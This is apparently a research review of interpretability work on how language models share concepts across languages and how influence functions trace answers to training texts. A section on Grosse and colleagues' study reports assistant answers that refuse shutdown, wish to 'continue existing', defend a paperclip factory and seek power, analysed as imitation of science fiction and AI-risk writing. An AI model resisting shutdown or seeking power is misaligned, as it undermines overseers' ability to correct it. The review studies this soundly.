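
The state $h$ has no language component. A word's score is the dot product of its vector with $h$, which is 0.8 for "flower" and 0.6 for 花. The English word scores higher only because its vector points more towards the concept.

Wendler and colleagues favour the second reading. They measured how closely the state aligned with the model's output vocabulary, on a scale where a typical token scores 100%. The score stayed at about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. Most of the state in the middle layers therefore points in directions that do not affect the next word, and it could hold a concept together with other information. But the logit lens cannot show what those directions encode, so this evidence is consistent with both readings.

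### Separating a concept from its language

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching instead. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and with prompts that contained five example translations and a word to translate. In one run the model translated "book" from German into Italian. In another it translated "lemon" from French into Chinese. The researchers saved the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt and inserted it at the same layer of the second. The result depended on the layer:

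| Layer patched | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | the Chinese word for "lemon" |
| 12–16 | *limone*, the Italian word for "lemon" |
| 17–31 | *libro*, the Italian word for "book" |

Up to layer 11, the saved state contains nothing specific to the translation, and the later layers still compute the answer from the French prompt. By layer 12, it contains the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept of a book, so the model translates the French word for "lemon" into Italian. After that, it contains both. The model therefore determines the output language before the concept, although the two steps overlap more in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B.

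This order is compatible with two hypotheses. Under the first, the model represents a concept separately from its language and needs only one procedure per output language to turn the concept into a word. Under the second, every concept is tied to a language, so "book" in German and "book" in Dutch are different representations, and the model needs a separate procedure for each pair of languages.

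To separate them, Dumas and colleagues averaged one concept over several languages. They ran five prompts that all translated the word for "book", with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as the output languages. In each run they saved the residual stream at the last token of the word for "book". They then inserted the average at the last token of *citron* ("lemon") in the French-to-Chinese prompt, at a chosen layer and every layer after it. If the first hypothesis is right, each saved state is roughly a concept part plus a language part:

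$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} h_i = z_{\text{BOOK}} + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\text{language } i}$$

If every part has a strength of 1, the average keeps "book" at full strength and reduces the part for each of the five languages to 0.2. On the second hypothesis there is no common part, so the average would contain five unrelated representations, each at a strength of 0.2, and a procedure built for one pair of languages should work poorly on the mixture.

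The model produced the Chinese word for "book". Across 200 pairs of prompts, the averaged state worked when the patching began at any layer from 0 to 15. It also made the right word more likely than a state from a single language pair did. Averaging over five different sets of examples in the same two languages did not produce this gain, so the benefit came from mixing languages. The gain also appeared in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, which its developers trained to be multilingual.

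In the main experiment, Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer. This weakens the result, because a fifth of the average came from the word the model had to produce. In a second experiment, Dumas and colleagues inserted averaged states into prompts that asked for a definition. The English definitions did not have this problem because none of their source prompts contained English. The model's definitions were about as close in meaning to dictionary definitions as those it wrote when it saw the word itself, or slightly closer. This shows that an averaged concept can guide a whole phrase, whereas most patching experiments check only one token.

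The concepts were all things one can draw, such as a book or a lemon. Dumas and colleagues note that they did not test words that have no equivalent in many languages, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### When shared concepts form, and how good they are

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging experiment at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for European languages. They used 398 nouns, many of them abstract, and averaged over up to 42 language pairs. These pairs never included English or either of the languages in the prompt that received the patch, which closes the gap in the earlier design. The model also had to write the whole word correctly, whereas Dumas and colleagues measured the probability of its first token.

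For most pairs of languages, patching in the averaged concept produced the right word at least as often as ordinary translation did, even early in training. The early result is weak evidence, because the model at first copied words more than it translated them. Comparing the average with states from English-only prompts is more informative. If concepts started out tied to single languages and merged later, the English-only states should have worked much better than the average early in training. They worked slightly better when the answer was in English, but no better and sometimes worse when it was in Chinese or Russian.

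Shared concepts were easier to turn into some languages than others. Patching improved on ordinary translation most when the answer was in English, less in Chinese and least in Russian, which had the least training data of the three. Translation into and out of the less common languages got better in the last tenth of training, when the developers added texts translated between many languages, not just to and from English.

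Native speakers then reviewed the patched answers. Mistakes were more often partly right, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor", than entirely wrong. The average seems to carry much of a word's meaning even when it doesn't produce the correct word.

Their analysis also changes the explanation for why averaging helps. The French *avocat* can mean a lawyer or an avocado. Without patching, the model answered "avocado", and with patching it gave the expected answer, "attorney". It copied *tour* unchanged into English without the patch, but wrote "tower" with it. Few other languages use one word for both lawyers and avocados. In cases like these, averaging helped by removing an ambiguity peculiar to French, not by making the model better at translating.

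This is useful in a vocabulary test, but the sense that most languages share is not always the one a person means. An average over many words for "gutter" would lean towards whichever kind is more common across languages, whether or not the person means the kind on a roof. Körner and colleagues saw something similar with *mañana*, where patching changed the answer from "morning" to "tomorrow". Both translations are correct, and choosing between them requires context.

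### An operation, an operand and a language

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines a task that is closer to a request than a single noun is, though still not a request itself. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the statement 'The opposite of "small" is' in English, French and Chinese.

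Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name. The researchers could then graph the features that led to an answer and their effects on one another.

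The three graphs had the same overall shape. Features for smallness became active at the word "small", and features for opposites became active at the end of the prompt. Together they activated features for largeness. A separate group of features responded to cues such as an opening quotation mark in a French text and determined the language of the answer. Of the 27 features that the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, though only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs.

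Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by replacing each part in Claude itself:

- **Operation.** They suppressed the features for opposites and inserted features for synonyms, which they had found with an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- **Operand.** They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
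- **Language.** They replaced the early features that identify the language. The model gave the same answer in a different language.

The first swap is close to the experiment that claim 3 requires. The prompt is still a plain French request for an opposite, but the model stops giving one when its representation of the operation changes. The model is also post-trained, whereas most evidence on function vectors comes from base models. The result's weakness is that the researchers inserted the synonym features at six times their normal strength, and the swap only began to work at about four times. That threshold was similar in all three languages, as expected if they share a mechanism, but such a strong input could also override whatever the model normally does.

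The transcoder reproduces the model's activity imperfectly, and the researchers fill the gaps with error terms that nobody can interpret. It also replaces only the MLPs and takes the attention patterns as given. The graph therefore cannot show changes in which tokens attention heads attend to, and the step from "opposite" and "small" to "large" seems to depend on such changes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes. The swaps are stronger evidence than the graphs because they changed the real model's output.

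### How much models share, and whether English is the centre

One prompt cannot show how common shared features are, so Lindsey and colleagues translated paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese and recorded which features were active in each version. For every pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If an English paragraph and its French version each activate 300 features, and 100 of these are the same, the overlap is 100 out of 500, or 20%. They compared the overlap between translations with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs, since some features are active for almost any text.

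The overlap was highest in the middle layers. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the shared proportion in Claude 3.5 Haiku was more than twice that in the smaller model.

This result is the usual source for the claim that larger models are more abstract, but it compares only two models, and newer ones do not all fit the pattern. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measured how much more often than a baseline the same groups of features were active in matching English and Mandarin sentences. The excess fell as model size increased, from 0.0487 in Qwen3-4B to 0.0430 in the 8-billion-parameter version and 0.0392 in the 32-billion-parameter one. The two studies define features differently, so their figures don't directly contradict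 each other.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude's features for largeness were multilingual but had stronger direct connections to "large" and "big" than to the equivalent words in other languages. Those words relied more on language-specific features. English is thus something like the default output of a shared system, which supports the second reading of Wendler and colleagues' results.

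A model's training data could still make English the glue that holds the shared concepts together. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training small models on different mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. For each feature $f$ they calculated the share $p_l(f)$ of its activity that fell in each language $l$, and scored how evenly it was spread:

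$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

After rescaling, a feature that responds equally to all five languages scores 1, one that responds equally to only two scores 0.43, and one that responds only to Arabic scores 0. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, high in the middle and low again at the end, whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training data. A model trained on only the four non-English languages showed the same pattern.

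The score depends only on where a feature is active, not on what it responds to, so a feature for commas could score 1. The comparison with unrelated paragraphs in Lindsey and colleagues' study guards against this problem. Harrasse and colleagues also traced individual sentences and found groups of features in the middle layers that several languages shared. This sharing does not seem to require a dominant language.

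Some of the similarity between languages may not depend on training one model on both. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, 2025) reports that models trained on different languages arrange meanings in similar ways, especially in their middle layers. A likely reason is that people write about much the same world in every language. Separate models do not share an internal state, but this similarity would make it easier for a single model to merge the arrangements from different languages.

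### Task vectors that cross languages

Lindsey and colleagues point out that the features for opposites in Claude resemble function vectors. Function vectors in the strict sense are less neutral between languages. Opiełka and colleagues found that a vector derived from French word pairs makes a model more likely to answer in French.

*Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues, 2026) studied translation, where the vector might have to specify a language. The researchers extracted vectors from English words paired with French, German or Spanish translations in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They then added each vector while the model processed a single English word. The prompt did not name a target language, so they could check one list of predictions for the right word in ten languages.

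The right word moved up the list in all ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The search for important heads also gave similar results for the three language pairs. The three vectors shared eight of their ten strongest heads in Gemma 2 2B, seven in Llama 3.2 3B and six in Tiny Aya.

A higher rank is only a modest success because, as Laiyk and colleagues note, a word could climb from 10,000th to 5,000th place and still have no chance of appearing. The effect was also uneven in their examples. For "password" in Llama 3.2 3B, the vector raised the probability of the Spanish *contraseña* by 21 percentage points, but that of the Chinese, Japanese and Czech words by half a point or less. Some of the words that rose were not translations, such as "laptop" for "notebook" and "kale" for "spinach". The vector may therefore raise words related to the input in general, and a comparison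 with a vector for a different task would help to rule this out.

Removing the vector gives better evidence that the models use it. With $u$ as the vector scaled to length 1 and $\alpha$ as the strength of the removal, Laiyk and colleagues subtracted the part of the residual stream that points along it:

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot u)\,u$$

This lowered the ranking of the correct translations, both in the language the vector came from and in others. Scores on 11 general tests changed little, falling by at most three percentage points. So the direction matters for translation into several languages but has little effect on what those tests measure.

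Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, tested a harder task, identifying the emotions in a sentence. Their prompts contained a written instruction and a list of possible emotions. They built each vector from examples in one language and added it to Qwen3-8B while the model judged sentences in another. The table shows scores out of 100, which rise when a model finds the right emotions and fall when it names others.

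| Source of the vector | English sentences | German | Chinese | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 36.4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 41.4 | 52.5 |
| English examples | 53.7 | 44.1 | 44.2 | 62.4 | 72.1 |
| Chinese examples | 51.5 | 41.3 | 43.5 | 60.5 | 71.2 |
| Russian examples | 52.1 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 62.3 | 74.5 |

The language of the examples made very little difference. An English vector helped with Chinese sentences slightly more than a Chinese vector did. This result is better evidence of a shared task representation than a shared noun representation would be, because the model has to apply the task to a new sentence each time.

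Some of the gain probably came simply from steering the model towards naming an emotion, which would help in every language because the categories are the same. The model already had the instruction, but its low scores suggest that it often replied in the wrong form. When Xue and colleagues added irrelevant options such as colours and nations to the list, the model scored zero on Chinese sentences, and the English vector raised its score to 41.4. Even with this steering, the model would have to recognise the right emotion by itself, which fits the view that a function vector triggers an ability stored elsewhere.

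### From a shared concept to a shared request

Shared features would help explain InstructGPT's French story, because training on English requests would strengthen connections that French requests also use. Dumas and colleagues suggest this as one reason instruction and safety training in English carries over to other languages. Influence functions provide a separate way to check whether training texts in one language affect answers in another.

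The meaning of a request also depends on how its concepts are related. "Write a story about a frog for my teacher" and "write a story about my teacher for a frog" contain the same concepts but ask for different things. A model that represented only the concepts could not tell these requests apart, even if it shared the concepts between languages. The study of opposites in Claude goes one step further, because it shows the model applying an operation to the right concept in three languages. But ordinary requests also include conditions, exceptions and prohibitions, and Stolfo and colleagues' vectors for avoiding a word failed to capture the prohibition.

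Shared concepts also do not guarantee that a model follows instructions equally well in every language, as the gaps between languages in *Imperative Interference* show. Harrasse and colleagues suggest how such gaps could arise in a model whose middle layers are multilingual. In their small models, failures outside English came partly from weak features in the late layers, which turn concepts into words, and partly from a tokenizer that splits words in some languages into fragments. But they studied single-word predictions, and failures to follow instructions could have other causes.

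The averaging method could test requests more directly. Researchers could take an instruction with a condition, such as "summarise the letter, but leave out the names", and average the model's state at the end of the instruction over five languages. They could then insert the average into a prompt that gives a different instruction about the same letter in a sixth language. If the model wrote a summary without names in the sixth language, its representation of the whole request would be shared across languages. If it only wrote about letters, summaries and names, the languages would share only the meanings of individual words.

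## Which training texts shape an answer

Patching and steering examine a model after training. Researchers can also trace an answer back to the training texts that made it more likely. Suppose a model writes that it would prefer to "continue existing". If the texts that influenced this answer share little with it except the word "existing", the model has generalised from wording. If they are stories about people who want to live, it has generalised from something closer to meaning.

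The direct way to test whether a text shaped an answer is to remove it from the training data, retrain the model and compare the answers. Doing this for each of millions of texts would be too expensive. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, estimate the result without retraining.

### From the question to the formula

The weights $\theta$ of a trained model minimise its average loss, which measures how badly it predicts its training texts. Suppose the developers give one text $z$ slightly more weight, $\varepsilon$. The minimum then moves by a small amount $\delta$. At any minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so at the new one the pull of the extra weight on $z$ must balance the pull of the training data as a whole:

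$$H\delta + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta = -\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ lists how fast the loss on $z$ rises as each weight increases. The curvature matrix $H$ (the Hessian) describes how quickly the slope of the average loss changes as the weights move. Where the curvature is high, changing the weights sharply raises the loss on the rest of the training data.

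The next step is to work out what this move does to an answer. Let $f$ be the log-probability that the model gives to an answer after a particular prompt. Researchers call the prompt and answer together a query. Multiplying the gradient of $f$ by $\delta$ gives the change in $f$, and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence of $z$. For language models, researchers use the formula in this form:

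$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla f^\top\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $G$ is a version of the curvature matrix whose curvature is never negative in any direction. The damping $\lambda$ is a small positive number added to the curvature in every direction. A positive score means that giving the text more weight in training would make the answer more likely.

A model with two weights shows what the middle term does. Its loss on the query has the gradient $(1, 1)$. This loss is the negative log-probability, so $\nabla f = (-1, -1)$. One training text has the gradient $(1, 0)$ and another has $(0, 1)$. The dot product of the query's loss gradient with each of these is 1, so plain gradient similarity ranks the two texts equally.

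Now suppose that the curvature is 9 for the first weight and 0 for the second, and that the damping is 1. The matrix $G + \lambda I$ then has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, and the influences are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = 0.1, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1.0$$

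The second text has ten times the influence of the first because it acts on a weight that the other training texts do not constrain, while the first acts on a weight that many of them depend on. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the correction as favouring influence specific to a concept over changes that disturb the model broadly.

### Two substitutions that make it usable

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Neither is true of a large language model, because many settings of the weights fit the data equally well and developers usually stop training before the loss has settled. The curvature is then zero or negative in some directions, so $H^{-1}$ may not exist or may have no clear meaning. Barez and colleagues note that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

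*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) dealt with this by changing what the formula estimates. The replacement, the proximal Bregman response function, starts from the finished weights $\theta^s$ and finds the nearby weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \varepsilon\,L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2$$

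The first term penalises changes to the model's outputs on its $N$ training texts, the middle term rewards a better fit to the text $z$, and the last penalises large changes to the weights. This version replaces $H$ with $G + \lambda I$, and it makes sense even if training stopped early.

The estimate therefore describes a small adjustment to a finished model, not a new training run. The method would probably miss a text that mattered because it helped an induction head form early in training.

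The other obstacle is the size of the curvature matrix, which has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 52 billion weights, it would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated the matrix using a method called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

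EK-FAC estimates each layer's curvature separately from two small matrices, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have 16 trillion entries, while the two small ones have 17 million between them. The two small matrices define a set of directions in which the weights can move, and the method measures the curvature along each one. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) summarises the rest of the calculation as rotating a gradient into these directions, rescaling it along each one, and rotating it back.

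In a test on an 810-million-parameter model, the EK-FAC scores matched the proximal Bregman response about as well as a much slower standard method did, and better than plain gradient similarity. This validates the approximation, but not the assumption that the response function describes real training. Retraining experiments test that assumption better. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports one set, which found that highly ranked texts are relevant on average but do not always contain the property under study.

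### Searching the training data

Even with EK-FAC, researchers need a gradient for every text they want to score. Computing these for a whole training corpus would take as much computation as pretraining the model. Grosse and colleagues tried selecting the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This took little computation, but it could miss the most interesting cases, in which a text and an answer share a meaning but few words. For most of their analyses, they instead scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages of 512 tokens and used each passage's gradient for dozens of queries at once.

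The study covered four base models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Some queries were simple sentences to complete. Others were conversations with an early version of Anthropic's AI assistant, a fine-tuned model larger than any of the four. For those conversations, the scores show which pretraining texts would make a base model more likely to produce an answer that a different model wrote.

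### From shared words to shared themes

In the best-known query, a person tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses and writes that it enjoys living and learning and would prefer to continue existing.

For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with this exchange but had little or no connection to it in meaning. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America, which had "grown accustomed to existing" under their own authority. Another was about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing" without a majority.

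For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts had a theme similar to the exchange but few words in common with it. The first was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal seems lonely as its crew prepare to leave it behind. The second was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. A separate search of texts with overlapping vocabulary found a piece in which the parts of a chronically ill person's body argue with one another as the person struggles through the day.

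Other queries showed a similar contrast. The table gives the texts that Grosse and colleagues chose to print, with their influence scores.

| Query | Text for the 810-million model | Score | Text for the 52-billion model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to trade a little harm for more helpfulness | A comment on parody containing "a race to the bottom" | 0.681 | An article on designing the objectives of AI agents | 0.126 |
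| A joke answer that Justin Bieber is Canada's prime minister | A post about the band Nickelback, which the joke mentions | 2.570 | A satire about Brexit in the Scottish islands | 0.096 |
| A word problem about selling clips | A legal text about clips in a lift accident | 0.411 | A worked calculation of the average number of friends | 0.081 |
| Completing a search algorithm with meaningless variable names | A text that repeats the letters A, B and C | 0.149 | The same algorithm in Java, with ordinary names | 0.015 |
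| How economists measure inflation | A passage naming the Consumer Price Index | 0.122 | A passage naming the Consumer Price Index | 0.055 |

The algorithm is the clearest case because the researchers had replaced the informative variable names in the query with single letters, so the Java version resembled the query mainly in what the code did. The contrast does not extend to simple facts, as the last row shows, because both models' top texts tend to contain the answer.

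Single printed examples can mislead. The Java program ranked third, below other code that included a sorting algorithm, and the calculation about friends ranked second, below a trigonometry problem. The researchers also excluded texts whose influence came from only a handful of tokens. These texts usually looked irrelevant, but it was unclear whether they were errors or real effects, so excluding them may make the rankings seem more sensible than they are. The Bieber query is better evidence because the description covers the top 50 texts for each model. The smaller model's top 50 all contained keywords from the joke, while the larger model's were satire, fake news and parodies. Crowdworkers who read the top texts for seven queries also found most of them relevant.

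### Many texts with small effects

A score of 1 means one extra copy of the text would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. By this estimate, a second copy of the Nickelback post would make the joke about 13 times as likely in the small model, while a second copy of the Brexit satire would make it only about 10% more likely in the large one.

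In the 52-billion-parameter model, influence scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight plotted queries had a text that scored above 1. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts had a disproportionate effect, accounting for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. But 1% of 10 million passages is still 100,000 passages, so answers like these seem to come from the combined effect of very many texts.

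Grosse and colleagues found no whole sentence or paragraph structure that the assistant had taken from a single source, which counts against the idea that it was copying. They also confirmed that their method can detect copying. For six queries that quoted famous passages, including the Gettysburg Address and the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the top training texts always contained the passage. The method could still have missed subtler kinds of memorisation.

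### Across languages and layers

To test whether training texts in one language affect answers in another, Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English texts for the shutdown query and the ten most influential for a query about what water is made of. They then translated both queries into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the same English texts on the translations.

In the smallest model, the English texts had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew with each increase in model size and was clearly visible in the largest model. This fits the other evidence that larger models share more between languages. However, the test used only two queries and did not look for influential texts in Korean or Turkish, so it cannot show how much of an answer in Korean comes from English.

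Because EK-FAC treats layers separately, the researchers could also see which layers accounted for the influence. On average, influence was spread evenly through the network, but it was concentrated in the upper layers for queries involving facts and memorised quotations, and in the middle layers for those involving mathematics, code and translation.

They then ranked the texts again using only a third of the layers at a time. With either the lower or the upper third, the top text for the inflation query contained the phrase "Consumer Price Index". With the middle third, the top text discussed other economic indicators, such as the trade deficit and consumer confidence, but did not contain the phrase.

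In another query, the assistant said it wanted to become superintelligent to "survive and thrive". The upper layers led to a text on how companies can "survive and thrive", and the middle layers to an essay on why a machine with a goal would try to preserve itself. These results agree with those of Lindsey and colleagues, who used a different method on a different model and found the most overlap between languages in the middle layers.

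### When the order of the words is reversed

Grosse and colleagues also found a sharp limit to this abstraction. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the influential texts nearly always mentioned the presidency before the name. To find out why, they invented a first President of the Republic of Astrobia, Zorald Pfaff, whom no model could have read about. They then wrote training texts that stated this fact in different ways and measured each text's influence.

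Rewording the text made little difference as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last. Changing the meaning reduced the influence, and removing the name nearly eliminated it. These results fit a model that learned from meaning, but the influence also dropped when the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", which states the same fact. Deleting everything about the presidency from this reversed text made no further difference. The remaining influence came from the name alone, and the model had learned nothing from the reversed text about who was president.

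Translation showed a similar effect. For a query with an English passage followed by its Mandarin translation, most of the 100 most influential texts also put English first. The researchers report that reversing the order cut a text's influence at least tenfold. In their printed example, the drop was smaller, from 0.116 to 0.030. But a text with only the Mandarin sentences scored 0.020, so the English half contributed little to the reversed text's score.

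One suggested explanation is that a transformer's lower layers are the first to process a phrase it has already read, while its upper layers prepare the words it is about to predict. Training on a text with the name first therefore mostly changes how the lower layers process the name, while training on a text with the name last changes how the upper layers predict it. The two sets of layers have separate weights, so what the model learns from one order does not carry over to the other.

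This matters for claim 2 because the two sentences about Pfaff mean the same thing, and a model that stored the relation between a person and an office independently of wording would learn from both. The result does not prove that full training has the same limitation. Influence functions describe only small changes around the finished weights, and the researchers say that a model might learn to reverse facts in ways the method cannot detect. But the same method found the shared themes, so anyone who accepts the shutdown result as evidence of abstraction should also accept the Pfaff result as evidence that the abstraction is limited.

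### Imitation at the level of themes

Three of the queries came from conversations in which the assistant seemed to play a dangerous AI. In one, it objected to being shut down. In another, it planned to make as many paperclips as possible and to defend its factory against any attempt to stop production. In the third, it said it wanted power and resources. One might worry that the model had worked out that staying switched on and gaining resources would help it achieve its goals.

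The training texts suggest a simpler explanation. For the largest model, the texts that most influenced the answer to the shutdown query were largely science fiction about AIs that behave like people, often with some desire to survive. For the other two queries, they were almost entirely articles about catastrophic risks from powerful AI, many of which discussed the paperclip scenario. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model was imitating characters and descriptions from its training texts rather than planning. They found no nearly identical sentences, so the model was imitating themes rather than copying text.

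They call this weak evidence against planning, because they would have expected to see texts about complex plans if the model had planned its answers, and there were none. But if a model had learned to plan from many texts, each one might have influenced it too little to reach the top of the ranking. They prefer imitation mainly because it is simpler and already explains the answers.

This finding makes abstraction harder to use as evidence of learned intent. The shutdown query is the study's most striking example of a model generalising by theme, yet the researchers see only imitation in it. An abstract connection between a story and an answer shows that the model has picked up what the story is about, but not that it has adopted the character's goal. Helpful answers could likewise be imitation. A model could carry out requests in an unfamiliar language because it has read many depictions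 of people doing what others ask and has learned to continue that pattern.

### What the method leaves out

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they calculated influence only through the MLP weights and treated the attention heads as fixed. Attention heads carry much of the information in function vectors, so the scores omit influence through the weights most closely connected with recognising a task. The researchers also acknowledge that they searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus and probably missed texts more influential than those they found. Later work has reduced this problem. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* describes a search of more than 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model, without sampling or filtering beforehand.

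For the question of intent, the study's most important limit is that all four models were base models. The scores concern how an answer became part of the range of responses available before fine-tuning, so they cannot explain why the assistant later chose that answer over another. They would be the same whether labellers had rewarded or penalised the assistant's refusal to be shut down. The study therefore cannot show what training on instructions or approval taught the assistant.

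Extending the method to fine-tuning is difficult. Fine-tuning uses few examples relative to the number of weights it can change, and many different settings of those weights would fit the examples. The training algorithm and what the model learned in pretraining determine which setting it reaches, and current influence functions do not model this. Some researchers have begun to work on the extension. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) calculates influence for the examples in instruction fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) says a critical gap remains and proposes a way to score the model's own attempts at a task by their influence.

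### Facts and procedures

If a model follows a request by applying a general procedure, the same training texts should help it with many requests of the same kind. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues tested this for simple mathematics in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and used EK-FAC influence functions to score 5 million documents from the models' shared training data.

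Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 that required reasoning in steps. Both models had to find the slope of a line through two points. The smaller one also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations.

For every pair of questions, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two sets of 5 million scores. A correlation near 1 means the same documents help with both questions. Control questions resembled the reasoning questions but contained their own answers, such as "The slope of the line is −22. What is the slope of the line?" In the smaller model, the average correlation was 0.32 between two slope questions, but only 0.05 between a slope question and this control.

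For a stricter comparison, they found the highest correlation between a question of each kind and one of a different kind, then counted how many pairs of the same kind exceeded it:

| Kind of question | Model | Pairs above the highest outside correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7 billion | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 of 190 |
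| Facts | 7 billion | 5 of 780 |
| Facts | 35 billion | 0 of 780 |

The documents that help with one slope question thus tend to help with others, even though the numbers differ, while each factual question depends on its own documents. The result for linear equations is much weaker, and Ruis and colleagues attribute most of it to superficial similarities. The layout of the answers also matters for slope questions. The correlation was 0.89 for two questions whose answers had identical steps and formatting, and 0.55 for another pair with the same steps but fewer line breaks in one answer.

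The content of the documents supports the distinction between factual and reasoning questions. In the 500 most influential documents for each factual question, Ruis and colleagues found the answer to 55% of the questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, they found a full set of steps only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one.

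The training documents that most influenced answers to slope questions often explained how to calculate a slope. One was a JavaScript function that calculates the equation of a line from two points, and another was an exam question about the formula. Documents that gave the procedure in code or mathematics appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one.

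The researchers searched a random part of the sample of 5 million documents to check whether the answers to the reasoning questions were simply absent. For the smaller model, 9 of the 43 documents they found containing the answer to a reasoning step ranked in the top 0.02%, compared with 35 of the 73 containing the answer to a factual question. So the smaller model had seen some of the intermediate answers but made little use of them. The numbers for the larger model are too small to show the same thing. Four of its 7 documents with an answer to a step ranked in the top 0.02%, as did 15 of the 17 with a factual answer.

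Ruis and colleagues also compared how strongly individual documents influenced the models' answers, dividing each score by the amount of information in the answer so that long and short answers were comparable. Documents usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, and their influence varied less from question to question, as one would expect if the models drew on a general body of material when reasoning. In the larger model, however, the top-ranked documents accounted for a bigger share of the total positive influence for reasoning than for facts. The researchers suspect this is noise, because the top document for the reasoning question with the most extreme result was unrelated to the prompt.

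The two models had trained on the same data and shared 36 questions, but their scores for the same question had an average correlation of only 0.02. Even when both models gave exactly the same answer about the capital of Belgium, the correlation was 0.19. Ruis and colleagues relate the low correlation to Grosse and colleagues' finding that larger models draw on more abstractly related texts. However, both models often had slope procedures among their top documents, so the low correlation could also mean that most of the 5 million scores are noise and only the extremes are informative.

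The study's evidence from training data supports a limited form of claim 2. The models seem to have learned a method for calculating slopes, and to some extent for arithmetic, that they apply to new numbers. This fits the view that a function vector triggers a procedure stored elsewhere, and the documents are a likely source of that procedure.

Ruis and colleagues took the answers from fine-tuned versions of the models but calculated the documents' gradients in the base versions, and left the fine-tuning examples out of the ranking. They justify this with earlier findings that supervised fine-tuning mostly enhances abilities a model already has. That is reasonable for questions about slopes, where any competent labeller would approve the answer the person wants. It is less safe for a request like translating "gutter", where labellers might approve the wrong word, because the omitted examples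 could include those that taught the model which word to prefer.

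## Retraining experiments that check the influence estimates

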